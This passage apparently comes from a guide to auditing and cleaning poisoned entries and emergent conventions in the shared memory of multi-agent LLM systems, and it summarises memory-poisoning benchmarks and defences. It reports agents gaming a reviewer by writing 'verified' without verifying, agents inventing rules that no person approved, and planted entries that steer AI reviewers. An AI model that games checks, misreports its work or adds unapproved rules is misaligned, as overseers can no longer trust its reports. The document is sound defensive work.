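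A false claim is easier to find by random sampling once agents have based other entries on it. If one false claim has spread to 40 entries in a store of 10,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can then follow that entry's source links back to the original and use the read log to look for the other affected entries.

An auditor can also pick some consequential actions, such as large payments or changes to access rights, and check everything that the sessions responsible for them had read beforehand. This can expose an entry that only one session read but that caused a serious mistake.

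### Looking for conventions

Suppose 36 of 300 sampled notes begin with "zz". An auditor who checks only whether each note is accurate may pass all 36 and miss the convention. The auditor has to compare many entries to find the pattern, as with poisoned entries that mislead only in combination.

An auditor can find recurring formats by counting the prefixes, headings and key names in entries, by writer and by week, regardless of topic. A format that starts with one writer and spreads to others may be a convention. The turnover test can show whether it appears only because the model tends to produce it.

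Tabulating entries by writer and type shows who assigns work, who reports results and who approves changes. If one agent's sessions keep writing the assignments and another's keep writing the reports, the agents may have divided the work themselves, or their prompts may have assigned those roles. The auditor should check the prompts to find out which.

The read log can help an auditor tell whether agents defer to a particular named agent. Suppose an agent called K wrote 5% of the entries, but other agents cite K in 30% of the reasons they give for their actions. They may be deferring to K, or K's entries may appear at the top of every list. If sessions follow K's proposals 80% of the times they read them, and other agents' proposals only 40%, visibility alone can't explain the difference. K's proposals could still be better, so the auditor should also swap the author names on some proposals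 in a copy of the system and rerun the same tasks.

To find rules that no person approved, the auditor can search the shared state for words such as "must", "never", "only" and "wait for", group the resulting rules, and compare them with approved specifications and instructions. Rules that don't appear in those documents came from agents or outside material. Some may be useful, like the package cache rule that let only one agent write a shared file. A person should decide whether to adopt them officially.

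Conventions can also come from how the store works. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that access rules don't determine which memories become shared, last, and shape behaviour, so something else must select them. To study that selection, an auditor can compare the entries agents wrote in one month with those they still read six months later. If a search engine favours short, confidently worded notes, such notes will eventually dominate even if no agent meant to imitate them.

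A search through hundreds of possible patterns will turn up some by chance, so the auditor should search one half of the log and then test whether the patterns found there also appear in the other half.

### Storage, privacy and AI reviewers

Logs of reads grow quickly if they copy the text of every result. For example, 1,000 sessions a day with 200 reads each, at 2 kilobytes per read, produce 400 megabytes a day. Recording only the reader, the time and the version of the entry might take 100 bytes per read, or 20 megabytes a day, but auditors can then recover the text only if the store keeps old versions.

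The bigger drawback may be the loss of privacy, since a read log can reveal what each user was working on. The design in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory* keeps version history but leaves out conversations, reasoning and records of tool use. That protects users who share a workspace, but an auditor who saw how a document changed couldn't establish what the agent had read or why it made the change. A compromise is to keep detailed logs for a limited time in a separate place that only auditors can read. Agents shouldn't be able to write to them either, or the logs could become another shared store.

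Text copied into a log may survive after someone deletes the original. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory shared by several people, tested systems with 2,218 hidden checks and found a consistent tension between giving useful answers, respecting access limits and forgetting on request.

AI reviewers can read far more than people can, but they make mistakes, as METR found when it used agents to analyse the package cache. A poisoned entry may also contain an instruction that steers them, and a persuasive false entry may convince them. Reviewers should therefore be unable to change the store, and each batch should go to a new session with no memory of earlier batches. Reviewers should quote the passage behind each finding so that a person or a simple program can check it against the original record.

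An auditor can measure what share of bad entries a reviewer misses by working in a copy of the store and mixing known bad entries into the batches the reviewer checks. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted entries, its detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The rate may be lower for real bad entries that are subtler than the planted ones.

Missing bad entries has the same effect as taking a smaller sample. If 1% of a store's entries are bad and a reviewer recognises only half of the bad ones it reads, the probability of finding at least one in a sample of 300 is 1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 0.78, instead of 0.95. Getting back to 0.95 takes about 600 entries. People have to check every entry the reviewer flags, and most of these may be false alarms. If one entry in 10,000 is bad and the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, reviewing 10,000 entries produces about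 200 false alarms and at most one real finding. People should also check a random sample of the entries the reviewer passed.

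## Removing a bad entry or convention and checking that it is gone

An auditor who deletes a bad entry as soon as it turns up may lose the evidence of where it came from, and leaves behind whatever agents have already written under its influence. The clean-up should go in this order:

1. Save a copy of the store, its old versions and its logs where agents can't read it.
2. Stop reads of the suspect entry by taking it out of searches, direct reads and automatic loading.
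3. List the sessions that read it, and end or pause any that are still running.
4. List what those sessions wrote afterwards, and hold those entries back if agents can manage without them for a while.
5. Review those entries against their sources, and repeat the steps from 2 onwards for each affected one.
6. Return the sound entries to service. Restore a clean earlier version of each affected entry, rewrite it from sound sources, or delete it.
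7. Test the cleaned store with fresh sessions.

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that reverting a database doesn't clear bad content from an agent's context window. An agent whose session is still running could write that content back an hour after the clean-up.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in a similar order when someone deletes or corrects a source, or when a tool's interface changes. It first withdraws everything derived from the source. It then rebuilds what it can, and returns an entry to service only if the entry and everything it depends on have passed their checks. Skipping the withdrawal cut repair time roughly in half, but left all the affected entries in use during the repair.

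### Twelve readers and thirty entries

Suppose 12 accounting sessions read the false note that small invoices need no second approval and then wrote 30 entries. A reviewer finds that the note affected 5 of those entries. Two repeat the claim outright, one is a payment procedure without an approval step, one is a checklist that leaves the step out, and one is a monthly summary that mixes the claim with correct payment dates.

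| Action | Sound entries lost | Affected entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Delete the 2 that repeat the claim | 0 | 3 |
| Review all 30, delete 4 and rewrite the summary | 0 | Any that the review missed |

Deleting everything removes five sound entries for each bad one, and agents then have to relearn their contents. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) measured a similar effect within single sessions by deleting parts of coding agents' working context. The agents went back specifically for the deleted content, so they still needed some of it. In the accounting case, an agent that misses the deleted note might return to the public help page and save the false claim again. The auditor should therefore correct or block the source and put the right rule in the store.

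Deleting only the two obvious entries leaves three of the five, including the payment procedure, which may be the most harmful of all because agents follow it without seeing the claim it is based on. If 12 agents read each remaining entry, as 12 read the original, agents will retrieve the error 36 more times, not counting retrievals of anything those readers write.

Reviewing all 30 at ten minutes each takes five hours, and the reviewer may still miss some. If the reviewer catches 80% of bad entries, finding five suggests that about six exist (5/0.8 = 6.25). A second reviewer with the same detection rate would reduce the expected number missed from 1.25 to 0.25, provided the two don't tend to overlook the same subtle entries.

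*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, uses a score that penalises both leaving bad entries and deleting useful ones. It takes the harmonic mean of the share of bad entries removed and the share of useful ones kept, then multiplies it by a measure of how well the store resists the poison's return. If we count only the 30 entries here, deleting all of them scores zero because nothing useful remains. Deleting only the two obvious bad entries gives a harmonic mean of 2 × 0.4 × 1/(0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57, before multiplying by the measure of resistance.

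The monthly summary is the hardest of the five to repair. In *memorywire*'s test on 30 planted entries, no automatic method could remove a false instruction embedded in an otherwise sound memory without also removing useful content. The system sets such entries aside for a person to review. Filters for suspicious content scored only 0.036 overall, because a plausible false fact doesn't look suspicious.

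### Agents as cleaners

It would be less work to ask an agent to clean its own memory. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. Once a false instruction had reached memory, they gave the agent a general clean-up request that did not identify the bad entry. They then checked the memory itself, because an agent's claim to have deleted something is weak evidence.

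On average, agents removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of cases, kept all the required good memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In most of the failures, the agent removed the bad content but also lost at least one required memory, which was enough to count as a failure.

With the same memory system, A-MEM, agents running in OpenClaw repaired 87.6% to 93.3% of cases, depending on the model, while those running in Hermes repaired 21.2% to 48.9%. An operator who wants agents to make repairs should test the exact combination of memory system, model and agent framework in use, on a copy of the store.

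### Copies that a deletion does not reach

Ding and colleagues argue that deleting an entry has to extend to everything derived from it, including summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, skills and the copies that other users hold. Current systems do this badly. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark by Jung and others that tests whether updates and removals reach dependent entries. Systems scored 3% and 1% on two of its tasks.

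Zhao and colleagues found much the same in six ordinary memory systems, where between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained in service after a source changed. Their own system left none, but only because it had a complete record of which entries came from which. Because one lost link can hide a whole branch of later entries, removing 1% of the links at random left 17.7% of the affected items in service, and removing 5% left 61.8%.

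Private copies are harder still, because the auditor may not know that an agent has copied the claim into its own notes or that a user has pasted it into a handoff document. The read log shows whom to warn, but somebody else has to correct the copies. The copy saved in step 1 is also a problem if the entry contains personal data that someone has asked to have erased. Ding and colleagues describe this as an unresolved conflict between accountability and erasure. A restricted archive with a fixed deletion date is a reasonable compromise where the law allows it.

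Deleting an entry also doesn't undo what agents did because of it. The accounting team still has to find the payments that went out without a second approval. Ding and colleagues explain that restoring an earlier state of the system can add to the damage. An agent restarted from a saved state may word its payment request slightly differently than it did the first time, so the bank treats it as new and pays twice. The agent's program should record irreversible actions somewhere the restore doesn't affect, and check that record before repeating anything. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any form of rollback.

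Finally, a developer may have trained a model on sessions from the affected period. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a small set of added weights trained to use tools that were later withdrawn or changed. Repairing only the store stopped agents from using outdated entries, but suppressed 12.5% of what should have been removed from the weights, compared with 8.7% before any repair. Repairing only the weights raised suppression to 85.7%, but 83.4% of actions still used outdated information from the store. Repairing both raised suppression to 86.4%, and no actions used outdated information from the store. Even full retraining raised suppression to only 91.8%, and it took 8.4 times as much computation as their preferred method. Most operators can't alter the model they use, so their realistic options are to switch to another version or keep testing for the old behaviour.

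### Testing the cleaned store

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a claim is gone, because the claim may remain in different wording. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' behaviour instead. It compares agents that saw information before it was deleted with agents that never saw it, and separately measures whether they can reconstruct it, write it back into memory, and recall it in a later session.

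When all the parts of a deleted string survived elsewhere, along with a public rule for combining them, agents often rebuilt the string exactly. They never rebuilt it when one part was missing, even though the other parts were still exposed. These results come from a benchmark that used artificial strings, so the rates may not apply to claims in ordinary language.

To check that the false invoice rule is gone, the auditor could run 50 payment tasks on the cleaned store and 50 on a copy that never held the note. If agents skip the second approval 12 times on the cleaned store and once on the copy, that suggests the claim survives, whereas a result of two skips and one would not. The tasks should include month-end accounts and other rare jobs, because a dormant entry would not affect routine ones.

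Lin and colleagues describe a test called MemCut, which compares what an agent recovers through ordinary searches with what it can recover when given the surviving entries directly. If the agent fails the invoice tasks only when given the entries, the claim is still in the store and could resurface when a search uses different words.

If harm remains, rerunning the task with one entry removed at a time may not reveal the cause. When two entries contain the same claim, removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. Gao and colleagues also remove entries in pairs, which would reveal such duplicates.

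### Checks before an entry has readers

It would be better to stop bad entries when they are written than to remove them later. Gao and colleagues found that checks at the time of writing work fairly well against a single harmful entry. These checks often miss dormant entries and entries that are harmful only in combination, which look acceptable when they arrive.

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds checks at later points, for groups of agents that have both private and shared memories. It gives each entry a risk score between 0 and 1, based on eight weighted signals. The entry's source (0.24) and its history of passing between agents (0.20) have the largest weights. Other signals include instructions to reuse the entry and unsupported claims that someone has validated it. The guard computes the score from fixed text patterns and simple arithmetic, without calling a model.

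| Point | Main checks |
|---|---|
| Writing | Rejects entries that appear to contain passwords or other secrets. Quarantines those that score at least 0.50 and have a suspect source or history. Adds a warning to some others. |
| Retrieval | Withholds entries that score at least 0.48, and ranks the rest by relevance, usefulness, trust and risk. |
| Promotion from private to shared memory | Quarantines entries that score at least 0.34, and those with low trust or a doubtful source. |
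| Reuse by another agent | Confirms that the entry is active and that the reader may see it. |

An entry that scores 0.40 could therefore stay in its writer's private memory but could not enter the shared one. This strict limit seems to matter, because in a test on long chat histories, removing the promotion check did more harm than removing any other check. Task success fell from 73.6% to 60.0%. *Retrieval damage*, the share of honest agents' final answers that were wrong after the agent had retrieved poison, rose from 0.9% to 14.5%.

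The researchers normally used eight agents, three of them controlled by an attacker, and ran 200 tasks over three rounds. On tasks that involved choosing actions in everyday apps, the full guard had a success rate of 88.4% and retrieval damage of 0.1%. A version that used the same scores but filtered only at retrieval had a success rate of 65.0% and retrieval damage of 21.6%.

The researchers also ran other defences on the same memory setup. INFA-Guard looks for attacks spreading through the agents' communication network. PIGuard detects injected instructions, and they adapted it to screen memories as agents retrieve them. Each cell below gives task success, then retrieval damage.

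| Defence | Chat histories, Qwen model | Common-sense questions, Qwen model | Tool use, Gemma model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0%, 38.2% | 68.3%, 37.7% | 14.8%, 84.4% |
| INFA-Guard | 66.6%, 2.3% | 70.3%, 35.2% | 15.8%, 83.2% |
| PIGuard | 79.1%, 5.9% | 50.2%, 11.0% | 60.5%, 32.3% |
| MAPLE-Guard | 74.3%, 0.9% | 79.5%, 23.6% | 33.3%, 56.1% |

None of the defences was best in every setting. On the common-sense questions, PIGuard cut retrieval damage the most, yet agents did worse with it than with no defence, perhaps because it withheld memories they needed. In Gemma's tool use, INFA-Guard made almost no difference and MAPLE-Guard let through most of the damage. Adding MAPLE-Guard to PIGuard worked better than PIGuard alone in both settings where the researchers tried it. On the chat histories with Gemma, for example, success rose from 55.4% to 69.6%.

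Task success without an attack indirectly measures how much useful memory a defence blocks. With MAPLE-Guard, it fell by 1.5 percentage points on general-knowledge questions for both models, and by 1.4 points on chat histories with Gemma. It rose in the other seven comparisons, by as much as 7 points, so the guard may also have kept out unhelpful memories. For INFA-Guard and PIGuard, the only evidence of blocking useful memories comes from tests under attack, where it is hard to tell whether a task failed because the defence blocked a useful memory or because the poison succeeded.

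MAPLE-Guard has two weaknesses that would matter in a real office. First, it adjusts its trust in entries according to whether the tasks that used them succeeded. In the experiments, success was measured against known correct answers, which an accounting team rarely has. Without those answers, success on the app tasks fell from 88.4% to 67.7%, little better than filtering at retrieval alone. Second, it relies on honest records of where entries came from. Its benefit also shrank in larger groups, and with 50 agents it reduced retrieval damage only from 24.3% to 21.8%.

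### Removing a convention

A convention needs different treatment because it may be a response to something outside the store. Wiping the store removes the examples that new agents copy, but not the conditions that made the convention useful. For instance, after OpenAI cleared its package cache in July 2026, agents soon had a new message board.

If new agents with an empty store don't recreate the convention in a turnover test, removing or renaming its examples should end it. The auditor should check templates and instruction files as well as ordinary entries. Any new agent that reads a notice forbidding the "baton" folder still learns that agents once used one.

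If the convention comes back, the agents' tasks may still create a need for it. Agents that leave handoff notes in the "baton" folder need some way to pass on unfinished work, so if someone deletes the folder, they will probably leave the notes somewhere else. An official handoff field would meet the same need where people can see it. Similarly, agents would have less reason to prefix messages with "zz" if the list could sort by urgency.

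Incentives can also keep a convention going. Suppose a review agent approves changes faster when their notes contain the word "verified". Other agents may keep writing the word whether or not they have verified anything, and clearing the store won't stop them. The remedy is to make approval depend on a test result.

A convention may also come from training. To check, the tester can repeat the turnover test with an earlier version of the model or with another developer's model. If only the current model recreates the convention, the operator can try a different system prompt or switch to another model. The developer would have to do any retraining, and should also look at what the training rewarded.

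### Testing whether a convention returns

To test a remedy, the tester runs several copies of the system, each with fresh agents and an empty store, on the same kinds of task as before. Half of the copies get the remedy and the rest keep the old conditions. Without the unchanged copies, the tester couldn't tell whether the remedy had prevented the convention or the convention was just slow to form.

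Before starting, the tester should write down what will count as the convention returning and how long the observation will last. One folder called "baton" might be a coincidence, so the criterion could be that at least three sessions use the folder and at least one of them had read an earlier session's note there. The observation should last longer than the convention took to form and cover a similar number of sessions, since a quiet week with few tasks provides little evidence.

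Suppose a convention has a 5% chance of returning on any given day. It would be absent for two weeks about half the time (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49), so two weeks without it is weak evidence that it is gone. The chance of seeing no return falls below 5% only after 59 days. Running 20 copies of the system for three days each gives about the same number of days, but this only helps if the convention can form within three days, rather than needing weeks of accumulated notes.

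If the convention returns in 17 of 20 copies under the old conditions and in 1 of 20 with the remedy, the remedy works, at least for the period tested. If it returns in neither group, the test hasn't shown that the remedy was necessary. The tester should also look for the same behaviour under another name or in another place, because agents that stop using "baton" may have started leaving their notes on the issue board.
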